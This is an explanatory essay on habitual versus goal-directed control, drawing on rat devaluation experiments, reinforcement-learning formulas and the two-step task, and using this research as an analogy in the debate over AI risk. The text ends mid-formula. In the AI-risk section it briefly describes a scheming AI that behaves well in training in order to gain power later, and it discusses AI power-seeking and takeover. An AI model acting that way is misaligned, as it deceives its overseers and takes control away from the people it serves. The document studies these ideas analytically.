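# Habitual and goal-directed control in animals and humans as an analogy for AI

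## The question and the ideas it rests on

Habitual and goal-directed control are two ways animals and people select actions. Psychologists have studied the difference since the early twentieth century, at first in laboratory animals and later in people. More recently, people who disagree about how dangerous advanced AI systems might become have cited the human mixture of habit and planning to support opposite conclusions.

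Driving home can involve both habitual and goal-directed control. *Model-based decision making and model-free learning*, a primer by Drummond and Niv, gives the example of someone who has just moved house. The driver can work out a new route from the office, but may turn towards the old address while talking to a friend or listening to the radio. The wrong turn is a habitual action. The situation triggers it because the driver has often made that turn there, or found it rewarding, regardless of what its outcome is now worth. Working out the new route is goal-directed action, in which the driver chooses each turn because he or she expects it to bring a currently wanted outcome.

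In *Goals and Habits in the Brain*, Dolan and Dayan (2013) set two conditions for calling an action goal-directed. The action must reflect knowledge of what it leads to, and the agent must want that result at the moment of choice. Experimenters can check the second condition through outcome devaluation, in which they make a reward unwanted after training and watch whether the animal still works for it.

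Habits can produce sensible actions. Drummond and Niv point out that a person walking home by habit can still turn left at the correct corner, and that the habit formed because turning left there kept working out well. For the same reason, an observer often cannot tell habitual from goal-directed action. Before the move, the driver would have made the same turn either way. The two differ visibly only when the world changes or the driver wants something else.

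### Reward, value and two ways of choosing

Reinforcement learning means learning what to do from the rewards that follow actions. The term covers both a branch of computer science and a family of theories about how brains learn. An agent takes an action in one situation, reaches a new one and receives a reward, which reflects how good or bad the new situation is in the moment. The reward depends on the agent's needs, so water is more rewarding to a thirsty animal. A policy is the rule, learned or designed, that maps situations to actions. Value is the total reward the agent can expect from some point onwards. Joining the motorway is not pleasant in itself, but it has value for a commuter because it leads home.

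An agent can choose well without knowing why its actions work. In model-free choice, it keeps a stored value, or simply a tendency, for each action in each situation. After acting, it raises or lowers that value according to the prediction error, the difference between what happened and what it expected. When the situation recurs, the agent picks the action with the highest value. This takes almost no computation, but the values need a lot of experience to become accurate, and the agent cannot correct them from news alone. Suppose the driver hears on the radio that a road has closed. A purely model-free driver would have to reach the closure to learn from it. Drummond and Niv explain that such a driver could not use the report, because the stored value is a single total with no record of how much of it depended on that road.

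Model-based choice uses an internal model of which situations follow from which actions and what those situations are worth. The agent runs through possible sequences of actions in the model and compares where they end. It can replan as soon as it hears about the closed road. However, planning takes time and working memory, since the number of sequences multiplies with every further step. Small errors in the model also add up over a long chain of predictions, so neither method is better in every situation.

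"Habitual" and "goal-directed" describe behaviour that an experimenter can test for, while "model-free" and "model-based" describe calculations that might produce that behaviour. Dolan and Dayan treat the two calculations as ends of a spectrum. Expert chess players say they seldom look many moves ahead in the middle of a game, relying instead on a trained sense of which positions are good. Near the end, they work through the relevant lines move by move. A player can also combine the two methods, searching a few moves ahead and then judging the resulting position using that trained sense.

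### The claim about deep learning

Deep learning, the method behind most current AI, adjusts the strengths of the many connections in a neural network until the network's outputs score well on a training objective. The claim under test is that this process produces heuristic policies, which consist of many learned rules triggered by context, rather than systems that run a general search for the actions that best achieve an outcome.

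Katja Grace, a researcher on AI risk, describes such a system in *Counterarguments to the basic AI x-risk case* (2022). It consists of an enormous list of reflexes of the form "if X then Y". For example, if the body is in the hallway, it moves north, and if it is in the kitchen with its hands by its legs, it raises them to the waist. With enough well-chosen rules, the system might reliably tidy a house. But like the distracted driver at the junction, it acts without searching for ways to reach a goal, so Grace would not expect it to find strange new ways to tidy the house, or to keep trying in circumstances that its rules do not fit.

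The claim is about what is inside the network, and success in training does not settle it, because a network that scores well may contain a search, a very good set of reflexes, or some of each. In *The Hot Mess of AI*, Hägele, Gema and colleagues (2026) lean towards scepticism about search. They write that language models before reinforcement learning are "dynamical systems, but not optimizers", and that developers have to train them to act as optimisers. They add that systems that optimise some fixed quantity are a vanishingly small fraction of all possible dynamical systems. This is a good reason not to expect optimisers to arise by chance. It is a weaker reason to doubt that training will produce them, because systems that write grammatical English are also a vanishingly small fraction of the possibilities, and training finds those easily.

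The dispute matters because many arguments about AI risk assume that AI systems will strongly pursue outcomes. Grace sets out the basic case in three steps: superhuman systems will probably be goal-directed; their goals will probably be very bad by human standards; and such systems would then probably take control of the future. Goals matter for control because an agent that consistently maximises almost anything has a reason to acquire whatever gives it leverage, including resources that people need. A system that only tends to bring about an outcome in familiar circumstances need not take every opportunity to do so.

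Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, who think that building superhuman AI would very likely kill everyone, rely on a strong notion of this kind. In the online resources to their book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025), they say that an AI "wants" something when it reliably steers the world towards certain outcomes, anticipating obstacles and adapting as circumstances change. Soares argues in *Ability to solve long horizon tasks correlates with wanting* that an AI must robustly pursue some targets to do well at long tasks, though they need not be the targets its makers trained it on. He uses humans as an example. Early humans behaved as if they were trying to leave as many descendants as possible, but the later use of birth control showed that they had wanted a messier collection of things.

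If deep learning yields only heuristic policies, however capable the system, the first step of the basic case fails. Other dangers would remain. Hägele and colleagues expect failures that resemble industrial accidents, and they worry about developers who train systems on badly specified objectives. Nor does the claim about heuristic policies directly refute Yudkowsky and Soares, because they define wanting by behaviour. A bundle of rules that steered past unforeseen obstacles would meet their definition. So it matters a good deal whether rules without search can do that, and how far outside familiar conditions they would keep doing it.

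### Two readings of the human case

Humans are an obvious source of evidence because they learn a great deal from experience and have unusually broad abilities. A 2023 episode of AXRP, an interview podcast on AI safety research, discussed whether superhuman AI will look like "ruthless coherent utility optimization" or "a mishmash of contextually activated desires". The guest, Quintin Pope, was a leading proponent of shard theory. According to CHAI's summary, *The Shard Theory of Human Values* (2022), the theory holds that human values are influences on decisions that reinforcement has formed and particular contexts activate.

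On one reading of the human case, even the most capable learned minds rely mostly on heuristics, so greater capability is no reason to expect a single-minded optimiser. The philosopher Joe Carlsmith collects everyday examples that support this reading in *Scheming AIs* (2023). A person starts to want a cookie only when the jar comes into view, then reaches in without thinking. Traders, therapists and chief executives use gut instinct. A bond trader with the right rules of thumb will often beat a colleague who reasons out every trade, although the same rules might fail in cryptocurrency trading.

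Rebar, Vincent and colleagues (2025), in *How habitual is everyday life?*, prompted 105 people in Britain and Australia six times a day for a week to report what they were doing and how far it was habitual or intended. Habit started 65% of the behaviours, and people carried out 88% of them in a habitual way. But 76% also matched the person's intentions. Since 65% and 76% add up to 141%, at least 41% of the behaviours must have been both started by habit and in line with intention. These are people's own reports, and an intention is not the same as a plan, but the figures count against treating habitual and purposeful behaviour as separate parts of the day.

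Hägele and colleagues report a survey in which one group of people ranked AI models, well-known humans, animals and organisations by intelligence, and a separate group ranked them by coherence. The entities ranked as more intelligent were also ranked as less coherent. The survey measured people's impressions, but the researchers also tested AI models directly. They gave systems from 2025 the same tasks many times and split the errors into a consistent part and a scattered part. The longer the models reasoned or acted, the larger the scattered share. Larger models were more consistent on easy questions and, less clearly, more scattered on the hardest. Scatter is different from an absence of search, because a planner with a noisy model of the world would fail differently each time, and a pure reflex can keep failing in exactly the same way.

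On the other reading, a mind built from heuristics can still pursue a distant goal deliberately. Carlsmith, who describes the cookie jar, also observes that people given an arbitrary task, quite unlike anything they have done before, will reason about how to accomplish it and often do a decent job on the first attempt. Carlsmith calls this ability a "repurposable instrumental reasoning engine" and expects any AI that matches humans across diverse tasks to have one.

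Steven Byrnes, who works on the safety of brain-like AI, makes the point on a larger scale in *Why we should expect ruthless sociopath ASI* (2026). Humans invented language, science, technology and industry with the same brain design they had in Pleistocene Africa and with nobody to copy from. Byrnes credits reinforcement learning and model-based planning in the brain. The essay is a dialogue, and its imaginary optimist fairly replies that individual people mostly do what others have done before, and that even the best experts go only one small step further. Byrnes answers that the steps add up over generations. That is true, but we can't tell much from the accumulated steps of millions of people about how much planning went into each one.

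Byrnes worries about AI systems that would have to go far beyond human text. He does not extend the human case to today's language models, which he thinks get nearly all their abilities from imitating that text. Some readers of his essay objected that developers now put a growing share of training into reinforcement learning, which would make the two kinds of system harder to tell apart.

The two readings rely on mostly the same facts. Carlsmith accepts both sets of facts and places humans somewhere between brittle reflex and flexible pursuit of goals. Grace takes a similar view, writing that "We are all pseudo-agents, at best". Grace means that people push towards goals without consistently maximising anything, but adds that humans already seem enough like maximisers to be alarming.

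### Three questions inside the dispute

People can agree on so much and still reach opposite conclusions because they treat three questions as one: whether a learned system can come to plan at all, how often it plans, and whether occasional planning is enough to matter.

A single clear case would show that a learned system can come to plan. Humans are such a case if they acquire planning through experience. If genes lay down most of the machinery for it, humans instead show that evolution can build a planner, which is less direct evidence that training a neural network can build one.

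The proportion of behaviour that a system plans depends on what one counts. A drive home contains hundreds of small movements, nearly all of them habitual, and perhaps one decision about where to go. Rebar and colleagues found a similar gap when they separated the start of a behaviour from its execution. In the months before taking the wrong turn, the driver had presumably also found a new house, arranged to pay for it and moved in. Planning may have taken very little of that time.

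Whether occasional planning is enough for a disaster depends on what the plans govern and what the disaster would require. Grace points out that how strong the pressures towards goal-directedness are, and how much goal-directedness a catastrophe would need, are empirical questions, and that identifying a pressure doesn't show it is strong enough. Carlsmith thinks messy, heuristic-ridden pursuit of goals is quite compatible with the usual worries about power-seeking: "witness, for example, humans". But Carlsmith also suspects that some dangers require more goal-directedness than others. A scheming AI, one that behaves well in training as part of a strategy to gain power later, could not behave well purely out of habit. Its good behaviour would have to depend on a calculation that behaving well still served the strategy, and it would have to be ready to stop if the calculation came out differently.

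## How rat experiments separated habits from goal-directed actions, 1911 to 2005

A century ago, psychologists studying how rats learn mazes already disagreed about whether learned behaviour depends on a calculation about its results. In 1911 Edward Thorndike had proposed an explanation that involved no such calculation. His law of effect held that when something attractive follows a response, it strengthens the connection between the situation and the response, so the animal is more likely to respond the same way when the situation recurs. Perez and Dickinson (2019), in *A theory of actions and habits in free-operant behavior*, point out that on this account the animal keeps no information about the reward once the reward has strengthened the connection. A rat that learned only in this way would tend to press a lever without knowing what the lever gives.

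Clark Hull, at Yale, tried to turn this stimulus-response psychology into an exact science. *From British Associationism to the Hippocampal Cognitive Map*, a memoir of the field, describes how Hull rejected introspection, studied very simple tasks and tied every quantity in his theory to something observable. The main quantity was habit strength, the strength of the bond between stimulus and response. Hull hoped to predict the exact probability of each response on each trial by combining habit strength with drive (roughly, how hungry the animal is) and incentive (how attractive the reward is).

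Edward Tolman led the opposition to stimulus-response (S-R) theory. According to *Place vs. Response Learning*, a history of the dispute, he joked in a lecture that correcting the theory would turn it into "SOB theory", with an O added for the organism it left out between stimulus and response, and a B replacing the R because animals produce behaviour rather than muscle twitches.

Stimulus-response theorists and Tolman agreed that rats take fewer wrong turns in a maze and run faster with practice. The stimulus-response theorists often compared the brain to a telephone switchboard, which connects incoming signals to outgoing movements. Tolman thought that the rat learns a map of the maze and uses it to find its way.

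### Learning a maze without food

Tolman and Honzik published the best-known test of this idea in 1930. Each rat ran through a maze once a day for 17 days. One group found food in the goal box every day and steadily made fewer errors. Another group never found food and improved only a little, as a textbook graph in Macmillan's *Latent Learning* shows. A third group found the box empty for the first ten days and found food there from day 11.

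These rats had caught up with the always-fed rats by day 12, after a single meal in the box, according to Macmillan's *Latent learning of a maze*. Ormrod (2008), in a textbook account of Tolman's theory, adds that they later overtook the always-fed rats. If rewards build habits a little at a time, the rats should have improved gradually from day 11. Tolman and Honzik concluded that the rats had learned the layout during the ten days without food, but had not used this knowledge until they had a reason to. Psychologists call this latent learning.

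The experiment is weaker evidence against stimulus-response theory than many textbooks suggest. Jensen (2006), in *Behaviorism, latent learning, and cognitive maps*, reviewed 48 introductory textbooks and found some persistent errors, including the claims that the result proves learning needs no reward and that only a cognitive map can explain it. The rats may have had rewards other than food during the first ten days, such as getting out of the maze at the end of a run. That would also explain why the never-fed rats improved slightly. Hull's kind of theory also includes incentive, so it could explain the result as food suddenly bringing out weak habits the rats had already formed.

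In another famous experiment, from the 1940s, Tolman and his colleagues trained 56 rats to reach food along a winding path, then blocked the path to see whether they would infer a shortcut. *Tolman's Sunburst Maze 80 Years on*, a meta-analysis from 2026, found that the experiment replicates poorly and that there is little evidence of shortcutting. The only light in the original experiment's room was a lamp behind the food, so rats that appeared to use a map could have just been heading for the light. Latent learning has held up better, although *Accounting for sensitivity of latent learning to behavioral statistics with successor representations*, also from 2026, stresses that its benefit depends heavily on how the rats first encounter the maze.

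Rats often stopped at junctions and looked back and forth, and those that did so more were better learners. The hesitation faded with practice. Psychologists took this as a sign that rats first choose by searching a mental map and later rely on a more automatic process.

Experimenters turned from mazes to levers because mazes were poorly suited to settling the question. Dolan and Dayan explain that experimenters cannot easily control what a moving rat sees, and that animals may have special mechanisms for dealing with space. A rat may also be drawn to places it associates with food, regardless of what its movements achieve.

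### Making the reward unwanted

Ordinary lever-pressing fits both theories. The sight of the lever may trigger the press, or the rat may press because it expects food and wants it. Outcome devaluation distinguishes these possibilities because it makes the rat want the food less without changing any connection between the lever and the press. That connection would have formed while the food was still attractive.

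In *Instrumental Responding following Reinforcer Devaluation* (1981), Adams and Dickinson trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of pellet and gave them another kind free. Some rats worked for sugar pellets and others for grain. The experimenters then took the lever away and repeatedly made the rats ill after they ate one kind, until they refused it. For one group this was the pellet they had worked for, and for the control group it was the free one. The experimenters then put the lever back and counted how often the rats pressed it, without delivering any food.

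Rats that had developed an aversion to the pellets they earned by pressing a lever pressed less than rats that had developed an aversion to the free pellets. This happened whether the two foods had come on separate days or in strict alternation within each session. Neither sickness nor a general loss of appetite could explain the difference, because both groups had been ill and had lost their taste for a familiar food. The groups differed in whether pressing had produced the food they now disliked. Further tests confirmed that the two aversions were about equally strong.

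Later experimenters often taught each animal two actions. *Learning, Reward, and Decision Making* (O'Doherty, Cockburn and Pauli, 2017) describes a design in which an animal learns to press a lever for one food and pull a chain for another, and the experimenter then pairs one of the foods with illness. A goal-directed animal should mainly cut back on the action that earns that food, whereas a listless animal would do less of both. Experimenters can also devalue a food without illness by letting the animal eat it until it wants no more.

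The test has to withhold food because even a habit would weaken if pressing kept producing something disgusting. Balleine and Dezfouli (2019), in *Hierarchical Action Control*, report that very well-practised pressing falls off quickly once the unwanted food arrives. In a test without food, the rat never experiences a press followed by a pellet it dislikes. To press less than the control rats, it has to combine two things it learned on separate occasions: that the lever gives this pellet, and that this pellet is now bad. Withholding food eventually reduces pressing in every group, so experimenters have to compare the groups, especially early in the test.

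The inference takes only one step, but the rats adjusted at once to a situation they had never met, in which the lever was available and they did not want its pellet. A list of reflexes would have produced this adjustment only if it already contained a rule for that case.

### Reward schedules and long training

Several earlier attempts at the same demonstration had failed. Perez and Dickinson attribute the difference to the reward schedules. The earlier studies had used interval schedules, in which the first press after some time has passed produces food. Adams and Dickinson used a ratio schedule, in which every press has the same chance of producing food, however long the rat has waited.

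In 1983 Dickinson and colleagues compared ratio and interval schedules. They paired rats so that each ratio-trained animal had the same chance of food per press as an interval-trained partner. Devaluation reduced pressing only in the ratio-trained rats. They then got the same result when they instead matched the amount of food per minute. In this second comparison the ratio-trained rats pressed faster for the same amount of food, so each of their presses was less likely to produce food. A higher chance of reward per press therefore could not explain why they were more goal-directed.

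Perez and Dickinson think rats learn what an action achieves by noticing how changes in their rate of pressing go with changes in their rate of reward. Let B be the rate of pressing and Y the rate at which food arrives. On a ratio schedule,

Y = nB,

where n is the chance that a press pays off. A rat that presses twice as fast gets twice as much food. On an interval schedule, a widely accepted formula is

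Y = B / (tB + a),

where t is the average interval and a depends on the conditions of the experiment. As B grows, Y levels off at 1/t. For example, suppose that t is half a minute and a is 1. A rat that doubles its pressing from 20 to 40 times a minute then gets only about 5% more food. Every pellet still requires a press, but the rat has little chance to notice that pressing harder makes a difference.

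Longer training on an unchanging task also made rats' behaviour depend less on what they wanted. In 1982 Adams reported that rats given enough practice on ratio schedules kept pressing for food they no longer wanted. *Dopamine role in learning and action inference* replots data from a similar study, in which some rats trained until they had earned 120 rewards and others until they had earned 360. Devaluation clearly reduced pressing at the start of the test after 120 rewards, but not after 360.

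Perez and Dickinson attribute this to the steady rate of practised pressing. A rat that always presses at the same rate no longer sees its food vary with its effort, so the goal-directed contribution fades while the habit remains. If they are right, anything that keeps the rate varying should keep the action goal-directed, and some evidence supports this. Kosaki and Dickinson gave rats 20 sessions on interval schedules. Rats with only one lever became insensitive to devaluation, but rats with two levers that produced different foods stayed sensitive, even when tested with one lever present. While a rat works at one lever, it neither presses the other nor gets food from it, so it keeps getting evidence that each food depends on pressing the lever that produces it.

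Overtraining often fails to produce habits, however. Jonkman and colleagues found that rats trained on an interval schedule remained sensitive to devaluation throughout 20 sessions. *Context, attention, and the switch between habit and goal-direction in behavior* (Bouton, 2021) describes experiments in which pressing was rewarded only while a tone was playing. Devaluation still reduced the rats' pressing after as many as 66 sessions, even though they had learned to press almost exclusively during the tone, as if it triggered the response. *Shifting the Balance Between Goals and Habits* (de Wit and colleagues, 2018) reports that attempts to produce habits in people by overtraining have also failed repeatedly.

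The order in which rats become sensitive and insensitive to devaluation can vary too. Iguchi and colleagues (2017), in *Identification of an unconventional process of instrumental learning*, tested rats at several stages of training on an interval schedule, the earliest after only 2 days. The rats were sensitive to devaluation in the middle of training, but not early or late. Two days is hardly enough to form a strong habit, so the rats tested at that stage were probably insensitive for some other reason.

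Passing the devaluation test shows that a rat knows what its action leads to, but a rat that fails isn't necessarily acting from habit. Balleine and Dezfouli point out that it may also be confused or forgetful, or have trouble connecting what it knows with what it wants. Calling every failure a habit treats the absence of a difference between two groups as a positive finding.

Thrailkill and Bouton found more direct evidence of habit by moving rats to a different but familiar setting for the test. After brief training, the move did not change the effect of devaluation. After longer training, devaluation no longer had an effect, but the move reduced pressing, as one would expect if the original setting had come to trigger the response.

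### Breaking the link between action and outcome

Devaluation changes whether the animal wants the outcome. A complementary test, contingency degradation, leaves the outcome attractive but makes it come just as readily without the action. A rat that presses a lever because it believes pressing brings food should then press less.

Hammond first tried this with free lever-pressing in 1980. The first press in each second had a fixed chance of producing a reward. Once the rats were pressing regularly, he also delivered rewards at the end of some seconds in which they had not pressed. When a reward was equally likely whether or not they pressed, the rats did not keep up their pressing.

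But the rats were now getting many more rewards, and a rat that is busy eating has less time to press. Balleine and Dickinson controlled for this in 1998 by varying the kind of free food. Their rats had learned that each press had a 5% chance of producing a particular food. The experimenters then also gave free food with a 5% chance in every second without a press. Some rats got the same food they had been working for, and others got a different one. Pressing no longer affected how much food the first group got or what kind, but it still earned the second group more of one particular food, and the second group pressed more. Both groups had to spend time eating the free food, so that time alone does not explain the difference.

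### Two processes in one action

Even in Adams and Dickinson's experiment, the rats kept pressing after devaluation, at a reduced rate, for a pellet they would not eat. In his lecture slides *The Minor Puzzle about Habitual Processes*, the philosopher Stephen Butterfill asks why they slowed down but did not stop. Devaluation should not have reduced the pressing if it was habitual, and should have ended it if it was goal-directed.

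Dickinson argued that habit and goal pursuit are processes that can both contribute to the same action. Devaluation removes the goal-directed contribution, so the pressing that remains comes from habit, through something like the connection Thorndike had described. On this view, a particular press may not be simply a habit or a goal-directed action, because the rat may have had both a tendency to press in that box and a reason to do so. The everyday behaviours that Rebar and colleagues recorded as both habitual and intended could have arisen the same way.

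The 1983 comparison of schedules gave Dickinson and Perez a reason to think that the two contributions add together. In their model, the overall tendency to press depends on

I × g + h,

where g is the strength of goal-directed control, h is the strength of habit, and I is 1 if the rat wants the outcome and 0 if it does not. An S-shaped curve then turns this sum into a probability of pressing. Ratio training builds up both g and h, while interval training builds up mostly h. Because the experimenters had matched the chance of reward per press, h should have been about the same in both groups. Devaluation sets I to 0, which leaves only h, so the ratio-trained rats should have fallen to the level of the interval-trained rats. That is what happened.

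This is neat, but it rests on one comparison that had already shaped the model. Some of the leftover pressing could also have had another cause, such as rats checking whether the lever still worked or a slightly incomplete aversion.

### Damaging one process and sparing the other

If habit and goal pursuit are separate processes, damage to the brain might disrupt one and spare the other. Killcross and Coutureau tested this in 2003 by damaging two regions of the rat's medial prefrontal cortex, near the front of the brain. Normally, rats are sensitive to devaluation after short training and insensitive after long training. Dolan and Dayan report that damage to the prelimbic region made rats insensitive after both, while rats with damage to the infralimbic region remained sensitive after both.

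Yin, Knowlton and Balleine found a similar division in the striatum, a structure deeper in the brain. Rats with damage to its dorsolateral part, towards the side, stayed goal-directed even after long training. Rats with damage to the dorsomedial part, nearer the middle, became insensitive to devaluation early in training. Damage to either the prelimbic cortex or the dorsomedial striatum also made rats adjust their behaviour less when experimenters broke the link between action and outcome.

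Lesions with opposite effects are stronger evidence than a single lesion that makes rats fail the test, since brain damage can impair performance in many ways. Rats with infralimbic or dorsolateral damage pass a test that healthy rats fail after the same training, which general impairment is unlikely to explain.

Permanent damage before training might simply stop a habit from forming, but researchers can use temporary inactivation to study habits that an animal already has. Temporarily inactivating the infralimbic cortex affects these habits, and inactivating the dorsolateral striatum can leave even heavily practised actions goal-directed. So an overtrained rat that ignores devaluation may still know what the lever gives. An observer who saw only the habitual pressing would then underestimate what the rat could do.

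Damage to the prelimbic cortex impairs goal-directed action mainly when it occurs before training. Rats with damage after training can still act in a goal-directed way, which suggests that the region helps them learn the relation between action and outcome but does not store it or use it later.

These results leave open how the two processes interact. Many researchers think they compete, with habit taking over after long practice. Balleine and Dezfouli note a simpler possibility. Habits are fast, so a habitual press may be over before the rat has finished evaluating its outcome. Inactivating the dorsolateral striatum would then just give the slower process more time. The wiring is also unclear, since anatomists know of no direct connection from the infralimbic cortex to the dorsolateral striatum. They also disagree about which part of the primate brain corresponds to the rat's infralimbic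 cortex, so the rat results do not show exactly where to look for the same division in people.

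## The computational account and the two-step task, 2005 to 2011

The lesion experiments suggested that a rat's brain has two partly separate ways of controlling the same lever press, but they did not show what each one calculates or why an animal would need both. In *Uncertainty-based competition between prefrontal and dorsolateral striatal systems for behavioral control*, Daw, Niv and Dayan (2005) answered both questions with ideas from reinforcement learning. They proposed that habits come from model-free learning, which depends on the dorsolateral striatum and the dopamine neurons that connect to it. Goal-directed actions come from model-based planning in a circuit that includes the prefrontal cortex and probably the dorsomedial striatum.

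In the 2005 theory, the habitual and goal-directed processes both serve to maximize reward, whereas some economists had described a rational planner in the prefrontal cortex that impulse and emotion interfere with. The two processes use different shortcuts, because no brain could carry out the full calculation, and each is more accurate in some situations. Daw and colleagues suggested that the brain relies on whichever process gives the less uncertain estimate for the action in question.

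### How a stored value grows

Researchers usually write the model-free calculation in two lines, as in *Cost-Benefit Arbitration Between Multiple Reinforcement-Learning Systems* (2017). An agent in state s (a state is simply a situation) takes action a and receives reward r. It arrives in a new state, s′, where it takes action a′. It then calculates

δ = r + Q(s′, a′) − Q(s, a)

and adjusts the value it had stored for the first action:

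Q(s, a) ← Q(s, a) + αδ.

Here Q(s, a) is the stored value of taking action a in state s, the total reward the agent expects from then on. The prediction error is δ, and the learning rate α, a number between 0 and 1, sets how much each error changes the stored value. If the episode ends after the action, Q(s′, a′) is zero.

The agent usually cannot wait to see all the reward that follows an action before judging it, so it uses Q(s′, a′), its current estimate for the next step, in place of the rewards still to come. The drawback is that a reward changes the estimates for earlier steps only one step at a time.

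The rat first presses the lever, which drops a pellet into a tray, and then goes to the tray and eats. Suppose eating the pellet is worth 1, α is 0.5 and all stored values start at 0. On the first trial, pressing produces no prediction error, because the rat gets no reward for the press itself and does not yet expect anything from the tray. Going to the tray produces an error of 1, so the value of that action rises to 0.5. On the second trial, the press leads to a state in which the rat expects 0.5, so the value of pressing rises to 0.25. On the third trial, the value of pressing reaches 0.5. With enough practice, both values approach 1.

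As these values grow, the food produces less prediction error and earlier events produce more. Dopamine neurons show much the same pattern. They respond to rewards at first, and after training they respond to whatever predicts the reward. This similarity is one reason the model-free theory appealed to neuroscientists.

### Devaluation in numbers

A planner uses its internal model to work out the value of an action when it has to choose:

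Q(s, a) = Σ T(s, a, s′) × V(s′).

The symbol Σ means that the agent sums over every state s′ that might come next. T(s, a, s′) is the probability that action a in state s leads to s′, and V(s′) is the value of being in s′. If the episode ends in s′, then V(s′) is R(s′), the current worth of the outcome in that state. Otherwise, V(s′) is the value of the best action available in s′, which the agent finds by applying the formula again. Daw and colleagues call this tree search because the possible futures branch like a tree.

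Suppose that after training, the rat is certain that pressing the lever puts a pellet in the tray and that going to the tray lets it eat the pellet. The planned value of pressing is then 1 × 1 × 1 = 1, where the first two numbers are probabilities and the third is the worth of the pellet. The stored value of pressing is also about 1, so nobody could tell from the rat's behaviour which value it was using.

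Outcome devaluation lowers the worth of a pellet from 1 to 0. The planned value of pressing the lever is then 1 × 1 × 0 = 0, even before the rat presses it again. The stored value is still about 1, because the update rule changes an action's value only after the rat takes that action. The rat may well have learned that the pellet is bad, but the stored value is a single number with no record of which food made it high.

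The experimenter gives no food during the test. If pressing still produced the unwanted pellets, the stored values would fall gradually. With the same learning rate, the first pellet would cut the value of going to the tray from 1 to 0.5 but leave the value of pressing at 1. On the next trial, the value of pressing would fall to 0.75. This fits the observation that well-practised rats soon stop pressing when it keeps producing food they dislike.

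Thorndike's connection between situation and response involved no expectation. A stored value is an expectation of reward, although it does not specify which reward, so the theory changed what psychologists meant by a habit. Devaluation cannot show whether this change was right, because a rat with only a tendency to press and no stored value would also ignore devaluation.

### Errors about states and errors about rewards

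The two processes also have to learn different things. Reward prediction errors can correct a stored value, but planning requires knowledge of where actions lead, which can be learned without any reward. In *States versus Rewards* (2010), Gläscher, Daw and colleagues looked for both kinds of learning in people by adapting an experiment that Tolman and Honzik had run on unrewarded rats.

The researchers replaced the maze with a sequence of abstract pictures. At the first picture, participants pressed left or right, which led to one of two other pictures with probabilities of 70% and 30%. A second press led to one of three final pictures. For the first 80 trials, the participants pressed the buttons they were told to and earned nothing. The researchers then told them that the final pictures were worth 0, 10 and 25 cents, and let them choose freely for another 80 trials.

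Stored values could not have helped on the first free trial, because no choice had yet earned a reward. People could do better than chance only by combining what they had seen in the first session with the newly announced prizes. Of the 18 people analysed, 13 chose the better button. Random guessing would do at least that well slightly less than 5% of the time, so this is fairly weak evidence by itself.

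A second analysis makes it more convincing. Someone who updates beliefs after every trial should end the first session with a slight bias towards the transitions seen most recently, and this bias should affect later choices. Gläscher and colleagues shuffled the order of the first session's trials 1,000 times in their model. The true order explained the participants' later choices better than 99.6% of the shuffled orders.

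The model learns transitions from a state prediction error, which measures how surprising it is to arrive in a particular state:

δ = 1 − T(s, a, s′).

It then raises the estimated probability of that transition by ηδ, where η is another learning rate, and lowers the probabilities of the alternatives so that the total is still 1. Suppose a person initially thinks a left press is equally likely to lead to either picture. The first transition produces an error of 0.5. With a learning rate of 0.21, which best fitted the participants, the estimate for the picture that appeared rises from 0.5 to about 0.6. Unlike a reward prediction error, this error is never negative, and it doesn't depend on whether the new state is good or bad.

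The participants did all this in a brain scanner. Activity in two areas of the cortex, the intraparietal sulcus and the lateral prefrontal cortex, rose and fell with the state prediction error, even in the first session, when there were no rewards to learn about. Activity in the ventral striatum, the lower part of the striatum, followed the reward prediction error in the second session and showed no sign of following the state prediction error. People with a stronger state-error signal in the right intraparietal sulcus during the first session made better choices at the start of the second.

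Surprising pictures may simply attract attention, but unexpected money should attract at least as much. The researchers therefore tested how brain activity varied with the size of the reward surprise, whether good or bad. The state error explained activity in the intraparietal sulcus better than the size of the reward surprise did. The evidence for the prefrontal area was weaker, and the researchers acknowledged that they could not rule out attention completely. In *Effects of subclinical depression on prefrontal–striatal model-based and model-free learning*, a scanning study of 28 people, activity again correlated with reward errors in the ventral striatum and with state errors in the prefrontal cortex and, this time, the insula.

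A mixture of stored values and planning explained the participants' free choices better than either did alone. In the best-fitting mixture, the weight on planning started at 0.63 and shrank by about 9% per trial, to about 0.1 by the twentieth. Dolan and Dayan point out that nothing had shown the planner to be wrong, and they compare the decline to a habit forming rapidly.

### The two-step task

To study the mixture of habitual and goal-directed control, researchers needed a task in which planning would not fade so quickly. *Model-based influences on humans' choices and striatal prediction errors* (Daw, Gershman and colleagues, 2011) introduced what is now called the two-step task. Seventeen healthy adults each did 201 trials in a scanner.

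Each trial began with a choice between two options, A and B, which led to one of two second-stage states, X or Y. A led to Y 70% of the time (a common transition) and to X 30% of the time (a rare transition). For B, these probabilities were reversed. In each state, the participant chose between two further options, each with its own chance of paying money. These four chances drifted slowly and independently between 25% and 75%, so participants had to keep learning.

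The drifting rewards served a similar purpose to outcome devaluation. Whenever the value of X or Y changed, the researchers could see whether the participant adjusted the first choice accordingly. The two-step task allows this test on nearly every trial, rather than the usual once per animal with devaluation.

Trials with a rare transition are the most informative. Suppose a person chooses A, unexpectedly arrives in X and wins. A model-free learner becomes more likely to choose A again, because choosing A ended in a reward. A planner raises its estimate of X's value and becomes more likely to switch to B, because B usually leads to X. If the person had won nothing in X, the model-free learner would become less likely to choose A again, and the planner would become less likely to switch to B.

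| What happened on the last trial | Model-free prediction | Model-based prediction |
|---|---|---|
| Common transition, reward | Repeat | Repeat |
| Rare transition, reward | Repeat | Switch |
| Common transition, no reward | Switch | Switch |
| Rare transition, no reward | Switch | Repeat |

These are tendencies rather than certainties, since earlier trials also affect the values.

### One trial, worked through

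Suppose a participant has just chosen A, which led by a rare transition to X and then a reward. Before this trial, the stored values of A and B were both 0.50, and the participant valued X at 0.60, based on the better of its two options, and Y at 0.20. These estimates can fall outside the true range of 0.25 to 0.75 because they depend on a few recent wins and losses.

With a learning rate of 0.5, the reward moves the value of X halfway towards 1, to 0.80. If the reward also acts directly on the first choice, A's stored value rises from 0.50 to 0.75. B's stays at 0.50 because the participant did not choose it.

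Planning gives a different ranking:

A: 0.3 × 0.80 + 0.7 × 0.20 = 0.38

B: 0.7 × 0.80 + 0.3 × 0.20 = 0.62.

Before the reward, the same calculation would have given 0.32 for A and 0.48 for B. The reward therefore raised the planned value of both options, but it raised B's more, even though the participant had chosen A.

To combine these rankings, Daw and colleagues used a hybrid model in which each first-stage option has a net value:

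net value = w × planned value + (1 − w) × stored value.

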